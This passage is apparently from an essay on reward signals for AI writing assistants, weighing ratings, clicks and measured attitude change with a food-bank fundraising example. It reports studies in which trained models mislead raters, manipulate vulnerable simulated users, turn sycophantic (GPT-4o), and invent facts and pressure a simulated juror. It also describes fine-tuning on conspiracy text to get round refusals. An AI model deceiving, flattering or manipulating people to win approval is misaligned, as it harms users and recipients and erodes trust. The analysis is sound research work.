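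Another argument is that writers have to exaggerate just to keep up. In an article from the University of Bath, the economist David de Meza explains that people discount what others claim about themselves, but "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated." A business that assumes every charity inflates its figures will discount honest figures too. This is a good reason to expect some gain from exaggerating to people who can't check. If readers can check, a charity can instead make its honest figures easy to verify.

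### Invented citations in court

Court filings are the best-documented example of AI claiming too much to readers who check. A language model asked for a legal argument may cite a case that doesn't exist, or attribute an invented quotation to a real one. An invented case or quotation can look better than any real one a lawyer would find, because the model can make it fit the argument exactly. But the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look it up, which takes a few minutes.

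Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal addressed AI-fabricated material, usually after finding that a party had relied on it. It listed 1,398 cases in early May 2026. According to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), published by the legal AI company Vaquill, the total had reached 2,184 by October 10, an increase of about five a day. Of these cases, 1,492 were in the United States. American decisions involving a lawyer rather than a self-represented party rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

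Penalties vary a lot. In the entries from late April and early May 2026, judges usually just warned people who were representing themselves. Lawyers often had to pay between $1,000 and $2,500, and some judges also struck the brief or required training.

Opponents can catch these errors, as they did in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*. A lawyer's opening brief contained at least 15 invented cases and nine invented quotations. Opposing counsel pointed out the problem in April 2025, but the lawyer didn't address it, even in a reply, until judges asked about it in November. In March 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000. The court's usual formula would have set the amount at $16,500 or more, but the judges lowered it because of some mitigating circumstances.

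The client can lose far more than that. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, another Oregon case, two lawyers owed $110,204 in penalties and fees, and the judge permanently dismissed their side's claims. The judge called it a "coverup" when the lawyers tried to correct the briefs by deleting the invented cases but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported.

Courts also consider a lawyer's past errors when they judge new ones. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado fined a lawyer and the lawyer's firm $3,000 in 2025 for a filing with nearly thirty defective citations. In 2026 the same lawyer described a district court's decision as coming from a higher court. The judge doubted that this was only human error, noted the earlier sanction for "this exact type of error," and imposed another $5,000. The judge might have treated a single wrong label as a slip if the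 lawyer had had a clean record.

Judges sometimes make the offender pay for the checking as well. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The judge had already ended the case because of the citations. Software may also reduce the work of checking, a possibility Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

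We can't use the database to work out how often courts catch invented citations, because nobody counts the ones they miss. The increase could come from more AI use, closer checking or both. Many of these lawyers didn't mean to deceive anyone but failed to read what they filed. That makes the cases more relevant to writing assistants, since a user who doesn't check a draft can overclaim without knowing it.

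### Recipients who check and raters who don't

Opponents are the most dependable checkers because they gain from every mistake they find. A bank answering a complaint is in a similar position and already has the account records. If the customer writes that the bank charged a fee six times and the records show two charges, the complaint handler can see the mistake immediately.

Experts can sometimes judge a claim without looking anything up. A grant officer who reads fifty food bank applications a year knows roughly how much food $20 buys. There is less evidence on experts, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Knowledge therefore gave people some protection, but the difference doesn't show that they were spotting false claims.

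People who deal with a writer repeatedly may not check a claim at first but still find out later whether it was true. An employer learns within weeks whether a new hire really speaks Spanish. In an experiment that Tenney and colleagues describe, people initially preferred job applicants who claimed more, then passed over those who had exaggerated a crucial skill, even though these applicants were as skilled as the others. Regular donors may never get such a clear test, since nobody who gives $20 sees how long the food lasts, so overclaiming to them may work for years.

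A rater who checks nothing is like the participants who got no feedback on their advisers and followed the confident one whether or not the advice was right. In the sponsorship example, such a rater would judge the exaggerated letter as if it always had a 13 percent chance and the honest one as if it had a 10 percent chance, whatever the true value of q. Paid workers can't easily check the claims, because they don't have the food bank's accounts and the developer may have made up the charity.

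The user is sometimes a better judge. The food bank's manager knows what $20 buys and could correct the figure in seconds, but someone suing a landlord without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case. Users also have a reason to believe a flattering draft. In *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, van der Weele and Schwardmann found that people talked themselves into greater confidence when they could profit by persuading others, and that this confidence made them more persuasive.

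If developers train on these judgments, the reward model will score bolder drafts higher. Bolder drafts may be better for a letter to a one-time donor, but unless the training data distinguish between kinds of recipient, the assistant will make court filings bolder too.

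## What training does to the gap between ratings and outcomes

Premise 3 is that training on ratings amplifies the features that raters overvalue. If the food bank's manager overrates bold claims, that affects one choice among four drafts, but a reward model that scores bold claims too highly affects everything the assistant learns from it. The size of the problem depends on how closely ratings and outcomes agree, how many drafts the developer selects from, and how much those drafts differ.

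### The arithmetic of selection

When ratings and effects both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, the gain from choosing by rating is the message-level correlation, ρ, times the gain from choosing by effect. To see why, we can measure each in standard deviations from its average and split a draft's effect into two parts:

effect = ρ × rating + remainder.

The remainder averages zero at every level of rating, so choosing by rating doesn't change its average. The highest-rated of n drafts has an average rating of m(n), the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, so its average effect is ρ × m(n). Choosing the draft with the largest effect would give an average effect of m(n).

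O'Keefe's 58 percent corresponds to a ρ of about .25, which gives the following gains in standard deviations of effect.

| Drafts | Choosing by effect | Choosing by rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 |

Choosing the best of 12 drafts by rating gains 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 1.63 for choosing by effect. Generating more drafts helps, but slowly. A developer who chooses by rating needs about 50 drafts to do as well as one who picks the better of two by effect. The 58 percent figure is uncertain, and its confidence interval is consistent with a gain from 12 drafts of between zero and about 0.8 standard deviations.

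Suppose the food bank's drafts would bring in an average of five gifts per 10,000 recipients, with a standard deviation of one gift between drafts. The highest-rated of 12 drafts would then bring in 5.4 gifts, while the one with the highest true gift rate would bring in 6.6.

Nobody knows the true gift rates, though. The charity can only send out the drafts and count, and with so few gifts the counts are mostly chance. If it sends each draft to N people, the correlation between the counted and true rates is roughly

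1 / √(1 + 50,000/N).

With 10,000 recipients per draft, this is .41, and the draft with the most gifts would have a true rate of about 5.7. With 3,300 recipients per draft, it is .25, so on these assumptions a set of ratings is about as useful as mailing each draft to 3,300 people. A charity with a short mailing list may therefore lose very little by using ratings instead of the outcome data it could realistically collect. The shortfall matters more to a developer who can pool results from millions of recipients.

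### How a helpful rating can become harmful

In this model, choosing by rating helps on average as long as ρ is positive. But ρ is specific to a set of drafts, so ratings and outcomes can agree fairly well among the messages people usually write and still disagree among those an assistant writes.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the food bank's drafts differ in substance and in exaggeration. Raters like both equally, but exaggeration costs gifts:

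rating = substance + exaggeration + noise

gifts per 10,000 = 5 + substance − ½ × exaggeration.

Substance has a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a variance of 1.2, and exaggeration has a standard deviation of s. The covariance of ratings and gifts is then 1 − s²/2, which is negative when s is above about 1.41. The table shows the average result of choosing the best of 12 drafts.

| Spread of exaggeration (s) | Correlation of ratings and gifts | Gifts, choosing by rating | Gifts, choosing by true gift rate |
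|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .67 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 1 | .25 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | −.28 | 4.3 | 7.3 |

The raters have the same taste in every row. Choosing by rating adds half a gift when drafts vary as much in exaggeration as in substance, but loses more than half a gift when they vary twice as much in exaggeration.

An assistant could easily end up in the last row, because it can always make a draft bolder but often has little substance to work with. A developer who tested ratings on messages written by careful fundraisers might find a correlation of .25 and wrongly conclude that training on ratings was safe. In the same illustration, ratings are a much better guide to outcomes when the assistant never exaggerates.

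The half-gift penalty is the most important assumption. If donors don't notice exaggeration, there may be no penalty, so we can't tell from the arithmetic whether a reversal happens in practice.

### Training on approval

In one experiment, training appeared to raise people's approval of a model's work without improving the work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using rewards that imitated human judgments. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

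After the training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task and reward, but the work was hardly more accurate. People also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the question task, they accepted 65 percent of the model's wrong answers after training, up from 41 percent. The trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

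This evidence now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. For example, passages in the training data were cut so short that more than 85 percent of the questions no longer had an answer in the text. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. When the three researchers corrected one of the experiments, the evidence that the model had learned to mislead people disappeared.

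Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three experiments, so the programming result may still hold. They also say they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

Approval can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately. A developer who looked at average behavior would see almost nothing wrong. A writing assistant might similarly learn to flatter the few users who respond to flattery, which would make their letters worse without changing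 most users' letters.

The users in that experiment were simulated, but a milder problem appeared with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing the rollout.

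OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favor agreeable answers, but we can't separate their effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI says it missed the problem because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. As Goodhart's law would predict, users' approval was a poor way to check a model that had been partly trained on it.

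Wen and colleagues measured accuracy, Williams and Carroll measured the treatment of simulated users, and OpenAI described how its model behaved towards the people using it. None of them measured whether a letter written for a user persuaded its recipient. The user and the recipient may react differently to a letter. For example, someone furious at a bank may enjoy a draft complaint that shares the fury, but the person handling the complaint may not.

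### Training on measured attitude change

Researchers have also trained models on measured attitude change instead of ratings. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's view on a political issue. The reward model predicts how far a reply will shift the person's belief, given the conversation so far. In a later experiment, they used it for best-of-n selection. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

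Selection with a reward model made two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, more persuasive. Without it, they moved attitudes by an average of 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, and selection added 2.3 points, about a third more. Hackenburg and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that the smaller model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points.

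Selection helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 much less, adding an average of 0.63 points to a starting effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may be more alike, leaving less variation to select from. That would reduce the gain, which equals ρ × m(n) × the standard deviation of the drafts' effects. Reinforcement learning could still make a larger difference because it changes what the model writes rather than only selecting among its drafts.

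The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. With the reward model, the open models made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. The loss was greater for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. These made an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

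Hackenburg and colleagues caution against concluding that the models learned to lie because lies persuade. When they told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher than under the ordinary instruction to give information. Its effect on attitudes was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

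The instruction to fabricate is a fairly mild test because it changed accuracy so little. From the reported p-value, I calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 points for its effect on attitudes, which rules out a large benefit from that small increase in falsehood. More worryingly, using a reward model without any instruction to include falsehoods lowered accuracy almost as much as explicitly instructing a model to fabricate. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from somewhat different models and prompts.

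The experiments also offer an indirect hint about ordinary training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two differed only in the training that came after the initial learning from text. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so we can't tell whether training on user preferences caused either result. Still, a general-purpose assistant became considerably more persuasive through its developer's usual methods. We would not expect that if those methods tended to produce a reversal on attitudes.

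Hackenburg and colleagues did not train any model on ratings, so their results can't show how much better attitude change is as a reward signal. They also measured attitudes, not actions.

### When training on effects adds nothing

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They began with text from conspiracy websites, because the model had otherwise refused requests to make writing more persuasive. Then they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments from a data set published by Anthropic. Finally, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favor whichever had changed a reader's view more.

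In the experiment, 835 Americans were assigned to read texts on ten political questions from one of the three training stages, GPT-4 or a neutral source. Imitating persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage alone. The stage that used measured effects added only 0.03, with a confidence interval that I calculate as roughly −0.18 to 0.24.

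The most likely explanation is the data. Dalmiere and colleagues seem to have built the pairs from individual readers' answers before and after reading, rather than from averages over many readers. If so, a "winning" argument may often have won because it happened to reach someone easier to persuade. O'Keefe's objection to individual-level correlations applies here too, since differences between people can obscure differences between messages. The pairs also came from the same arguments the model had already learned to imitate, so the model had little new to learn from them.

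In the study, GPT-4's personalized arguments moved people no more than the neutral text did, a puzzling result that conflicts with much larger experiments. But outcome data are valuable only if they show which message was better, so the study's null result for training on effects is plausible. It resembles what happened on r/ChangeMyView, where the model trained on comments that had earned deltas did worse than models without that training.

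### Training on clicks

Meta had data that could show this, because its advertisers often test several texts in one advertisement while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took pairs of these texts, each seen by thousands of Facebook users, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They then trained a reward model on the pairs exactly as developers train one on human preferences.

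They used this reward model to train an assistant that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. The training penalized drifting too far from the original model, and it also penalized length because the model otherwise tended to write too much. A reward model that predicted each text's click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts than one trained on pairs. This result is useful for choosing between drafts, which requires only a ranking.

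For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this assistant, called AdLlama, or an earlier one that imitated curated examples. Click-through rates were 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama, an increase from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per hundred views. The confidence interval for the relative increase runs from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. This is the best evidence so far that training on recipients' behavior can change what recipients do, because the people who saw these advertisements had not signed up for an experiment and could ignore every message.

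The AdLlama study is also mildly encouraging about users' judgment. Advertisers decided which suggestions to run, and those with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more ad variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions more. If they are right, the training made the suggestions more appealing to users as well as recipients, and a reward signal based on advertisers' choices would also have favored AdLlama.

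However, the experiment measured the benefit of giving advertisers the new assistant, and part of that benefit may have come from the extra variations. Meta's system shows the best-performing variation more often, so having more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text was no better.

Advertisers also want clicks to lead to purchases. Jiang and colleagues explain that purchases would be a better target but are too rare to give a clear signal, as gifts are for the food bank. They both trained and tested on clicks, so we don't know whether sales increased. Ad text that made people curious without making them want the product would score well in both training and testing. The food bank's equivalent would be an email that many people open but few answer with a gift.

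The earlier assistant had learned by imitation, not from ratings, so this experiment doesn't measure a shortfall either. Measuring one would require a third group of advertisers, with an assistant trained on which texts raters found most persuasive.

### Simulated audiences that compare messages

Few developers have Facebook's data, and a cheaper option is to have a language model play the recipient. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message.

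The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but they also made more false or harmful statements in most of the tests, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description did not mention silicone. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results those figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of sales pitches.

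Qwen's gain of 7.5 points on social media came with an increase in disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. In the election task, disinformation rose by 22 to 27 percent for both models and both methods. But Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.8 percent to between 5.5 and 6.6 percent. Training to win an audience therefore didn't always reduce honesty, even within this one study.

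El and Zou used choices between two messages shown side by side to represent sales, votes and engagement, so in practice they trained the models on simulated persuasiveness ratings. They also tested one trained model on real people, who picked its product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This was another rating, because El and Zou asked which description would make people more likely to buy, and nobody bought anything. The test shows that training on simulated ratings can raise human ratings, but not how either would affect sales.

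### A simulated juror

A developer can instead reward the model for changing the simulated recipient's belief. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model playing the prosecutor had three turns to persuade a model playing a juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify any fact the prosecutor invented. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

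Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror who began at 10 percent, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterward. The number of invented facts also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors misrepresented real evidence more and put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief." They also invented more facts when persuading a buyer to view a house and when advising a patient on nutrition, although the researchers had not trained them on either task.

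To see what the reward encouraged, Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and instructions used. The tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief included invented facts, misrepresentation and pressure, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not favor logic over invention, and an invented fact is probably easier to produce than a good argument from weak evidence.

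The researchers also tested whether the models could tell that the facts they invented were false. They gave invented claims back to the models and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. Models from later in training were worse at recognizing the same claims as false, especially while still playing the prosecutor. So some of the inventions were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. If training on persuasion has this effect on a writing assistant, the assistant would be less likely to catch false claims when a user asks it to check its own draft.

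These results look much worse than the 2.2-point loss of accuracy in the experiments with people, for at least three reasons. Wei and colleagues used 100 steps of reinforcement learning instead of selecting from 12 replies. Their prosecutor could use only a short list of facts, whereas a model arguing about public policy can add true claims from its general knowledge. And nobody played a defense lawyer to challenge the inventions. Penalties for dishonest tactics reduced their use by more than half but also made the prosecutor considerably less persuasive.

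The food bank's assistant resembles the prosecutor more than the policy persuader, because it has few facts beyond those the manager supplies.

### Changed beliefs without agreement

It can be a mistake to reward even an accurate reading of the recipient's beliefs. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small Qwen model to win agreement from a larger one, which played people with hidden reasons for resisting. The 120 test cases covered subjects such as healthcare, personal finance and relationships. Each conversation could end in full acceptance, conditional acceptance, rejection or no decision.

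After each turn, Liu and colleagues asked the simulated recipient, outside the conversation, whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the recipient felt more open to the proposal than before. The training rewarded the persuader for increasing the probability of "yes." The second question is a persuasiveness rating, and the third is close to a measure of attitude change. The researchers then varied how much these answers counted relative to the final decision.

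| What the training rewarded | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 24.2% |
| The final decision and a judge's score for strategy | 35.8% |
| The decision and judge's score, plus the three answers at a weight of 0.5 | 52.5% |
| The decision and judge's score, plus the three answers at a weight of 1 | 30.0% |
| The three answers alone | 19.2% |

At a weight of 1, the persuader moved the recipient's beliefs about as far as the best version, but it won full acceptance much less often. Training on the answers alone gave the lowest rate of full acceptance, although another 37.5 percent of its conversations ended in conditional acceptance. Liu and colleagues explain that a persuader can keep making someone more receptive without getting a commitment. Similarly, in the petition experiments with people, the strategies that most improved opinions of a petition were not the best at getting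 signatures.

With 120 conversations per version, the difference between 52.5 and 30.0 percent is too large to attribute to chance variation in the test cases. The difference between 30.0 and 35.8 percent could be due to chance, so a heavy weight may have been useless rather than harmful. Each weight was also tested in only one training run, and another run might have given a different result. The recipients were all language models, so the best weight for real people is unknown.

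The improvement at a weight of 0.5 is as important as the decline at 1. Liu and colleagues trained on four attempts at each case. When all four ended in the same decision, the model could learn nothing from the decision, but the three answers still distinguished a promising attempt from a poor one. Fundraising emails have the same problem in an extreme form. If the food bank sent each of four drafts to 100 people, there would be an 82 percent chance that none of the 400 gave, in which case the manager would have learned nothing about the drafts. Ratings would still rank them, and on O'Keefe's figures that ranking would be slightly better than a random one.

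## Choosing a reward signal for a writing assistant

A developer who wants an assistant to write better fundraising emails could reward it for any of at least seven things. In the table, "blind" means raters don't know which version of the assistant wrote a draft.

| Signal | Cost | Delay | Noise | Fault it would reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's choice between drafts | Almost none | Seconds | High for one choice, low across many users | Telling users what they like to hear |
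| The user's edits | Almost none | Minutes | High, because many users send drafts without reading them closely | Vague text that gives the user nothing to correct |
| Blind third-party ratings | A fee per rating | Days | Low, with a few hundred raters per draft | Polish, and bold claims that raters can't check |
| Recipients' ratings | A fee, plus finding the right people | Days | Low, but the people are harder to find | Text that the audience admires without acting on it |
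| Measured belief change | A survey with a control group | Days or weeks | Moderate | A flood of factual claims, some of them false |
| Clicks or replies | Little money, but many recipients | Hours or days | High | Curiosity and alarm |
| Final results, such as gifts | Even more recipients, plus record keeping | Weeks to years | Very high | Pressure, and deception that recipients don't discover |

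The charity can collect the last two signals from an email it was going to send anyway, but half of the list gets the weaker draft in each test. The charity also can't email the same people every day to try out another pair.

Training a model on clicks can quickly magnify a fault. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that fine-tuning a model on the results of headline tests raised the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent. The word had presumably helped some headlines win their tests, but those tests can't show how readers would respond to a website that uses it in almost half its headlines. The paper proposes giving the model tested explanations of why certain headlines work, such as a gap in the reader's knowledge, so that it learns more than which words won.

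### Why developers fall back on ratings

Suppose a developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two drafts, using the usual 5 percent standard of significance. If the drafts' average ratings differ by d standard deviations, the number of raters needed for each draft is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

For a yes-or-no result, such as a reply, with true rates p₁ and p₂, it is

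n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

| Measure | Difference to detect | People per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.23 standard deviations | about 300 |
| Replies | 5% to 6% | about 8,000 |
| Clicks | 0.59% to 0.71% | about 70,000 |
| Gifts | 0.05% to 0.06% | about 860,000 |

The last three rows describe an improvement of about a fifth, which most charities would welcome. Detecting it requires more people when the outcome is rare, because nearly everyone takes no action whichever draft they get.

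The first row isn't quite comparable with the others. A rise in replies from 5 to 6 percent is only about 0.04 standard deviations, so the rater's task in this example is easier as well as cheaper. But drafts often do differ more in ratings than in results. In the charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues, authorship explained about ten times as much of the variation in ratings as in donations, so detecting the AI's advantage in donations would take about ten times as many people as detecting it in ratings.

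With 600 raters, a developer can be fairly sure which of two drafts people rate higher. But hiring another 6,000 raters might not make the higher-rated draft much more likely to be the more persuasive one.

Outcome data are more promising than the table suggests, because a reward model can learn from many uncertain results if messages with the same features keep winning. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training on 500,000 pairs of product titles from live tests. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes a reward model, trained on which of two email subject lines got more clicks, that picked the winner about 67 percent of the time. Each pair had one subject line by ChatGPT and one produced by simple rules, and choosing between those is probably easier than choosing between two drafts by the same assistant.

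A company without randomized tests might try to learn from its ordinary mailings. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns that outside influences, such as the time of year, can affect both the text and the response. For example, if a charity's December emails mention snow and raise more money than its July ones, it could easily conclude that mentioning snow increases donations, when people may just give more in December.

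### Predicting slow results from quick ones

A *surrogate index* lets a developer use quick measures without treating them as the goal. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how technology companies run experiments, defines it as a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-term measures and facts known in advance. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the method. It has two steps. First, the developer uses old records to estimate

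index(S, X) = the average of Y among people with short-term results S and characteristics X,

where Y is the long-run outcome. For the food bank, Y could be a person's total giving over the next year, S could be whether they clicked, gave or unsubscribed this week, and X could be their past gifts. Second, the food bank sends each draft to a random group, waits a week, and averages the index over everyone in the group. The draft with the higher average should raise more over the year.

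*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this. The groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The old records must still describe how short-term results relate to later giving. And the draft must affect later giving only through the short-term results in the index. A manipulative email is most likely to violate this last assumption. Suppose an invented midnight deadline brings in seven gifts instead of five. If 24 percent of new donors usually give again, the index predicts 1.7 returning donors instead of 1.2, even if all seven later realize that there was no deadline and never give again. Adding complaints and unsubscribes to the index would help only if annoyed donors complain or unsubscribe within the week.

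The index can also overestimate an email's value. People who click may already be the charity's keenest supporters and would have given more anyway. An email that gets lukewarm readers to click won't turn them into keen supporters. In the worst case, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), a change can increase short-term engagement but reduce the number of people who stay, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

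The method has worked well in at least one business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions from a surrogate index with the revenue customers had brought in after 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. Targeting customers directly by their revenue over the first one to six months was not detectably better than the company's existing approach. So the early data were useful for predicting long-term revenue but not as a target in themselves.

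### Turning randomized tests into preferences

Developers can also train a model on test results using the methods they already use for ratings. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra did this in 2024 with results from randomized tests, and their language model wrote email subject lines that got more clicks than human-written ones.

Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* how the ranking part of that method works. Suppose that in an old test of three texts, L did worst, M came second and H did best. The ranker learns that changing M into H is a better revision than changing M into L. Developers train it like an ordinary reward model, except that the test result replaces the rater's choice. The ranker only compares texts from the same test, so the audience and season are the same for each.

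Lee and colleagues used such a ranker at Meta to guide an ordinary language model. The model wrote five variations on a human-written text, the ranker ordered them, and the model wrote five more given the ranking. The team repeated this many times, had people review the best results, and tested 40 of the AI's texts against 10 human ones on real users. They first showed all 50 equally often, then gave more views to the texts that seemed most likely to be the best. The best AI text got 45.1 percent more engagement than the best human one, and in two further experiments the leads were 46.7 and 36.2 percent.

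The text that the ranker placed first finished 43rd out of 50 in the test. Lee and colleagues conclude that a ranker should be used to shortlist drafts and a test to choose the winner. They note that the ranker's top 30 included five of the six texts that beat every human one. This is weaker support than it sounds, because 30 texts picked at random would have included at least five of those six about 22 percent of the time. The AI also had four times as many chances as the human writers to produce the best text, and all 40 of its texts had been through the ranker, so the main test doesn't show how much the ranker added. The advice still seems sound, because testing a mediocre draft only wastes some views, while a good draft that the ranker rejects is lost.

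The food bank can combine signals more simply, by taking a weighted average. Suppose the manager splits the 10,000 recipients among 12 drafts and counts the gifts. With a standard deviation of one gift between drafts, the counts correlate with the true gift rates at only about .13, compared with about .25 for ratings. If the errors in the two signals are unrelated, their best weighted average correlates at about .28, so the counts add very little to the ratings. With 10,000 recipients per draft, the counts reach .41 and the combination .46, so the ratings add little to the counts.

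### Learning from edits

A choice between two drafts shows which one someone preferred, but not what made it better. An edit also shows where the problem was and what the editor wanted instead.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built a reward model from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. Each edited version counted as better than its original, and both had quality scores from 1 to 10. To test the reward model, the researchers took 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy, had a language model produce 20 edited versions of each, and kept the one with the highest score. Nine experienced writers then ranked three versions of each text, where 1 was the best rank:

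| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| A random edited version | 2.09 |
| The edited version with the highest score | 1.58 |

Editing alone helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from selecting with the reward model. Larger differences in score also predicted writers' preferences more reliably. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55 percent of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80 percent of the time when they were more than three points apart.

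The same reward model averaged 74 percent agreement with the judgments in a benchmark, but this is a simple average of five very different results. The model almost always preferred human writing to AI imitations of it, but it agreed with ordinary people's choices between AI responses only 51 percent of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these raters' judgments are broader and noisier. The judgments can't be pure noise, since another model agreed with them about 60 percent of the time. A food bank's donors probably have more in common with these raters than with graduates of writing programs, so expert edits may teach an assistant to write prose that donors don't particularly prefer.

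When the manager changes "a week of food" to "three days of food," the developer gets a correction that no paid rater could have supplied. When the manager adds a line about last Tuesday's delivery, the developer learns what the assistant should have asked for. These edits are evidence about truth and the charity's voice more than about persuasion. A draft sent without edits is much weaker evidence. Freelancers sent most of their AI-drafted cover letters almost at once, and some of those letters must have contained things they would have changed on a second look.

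### Testing the signal before and after training

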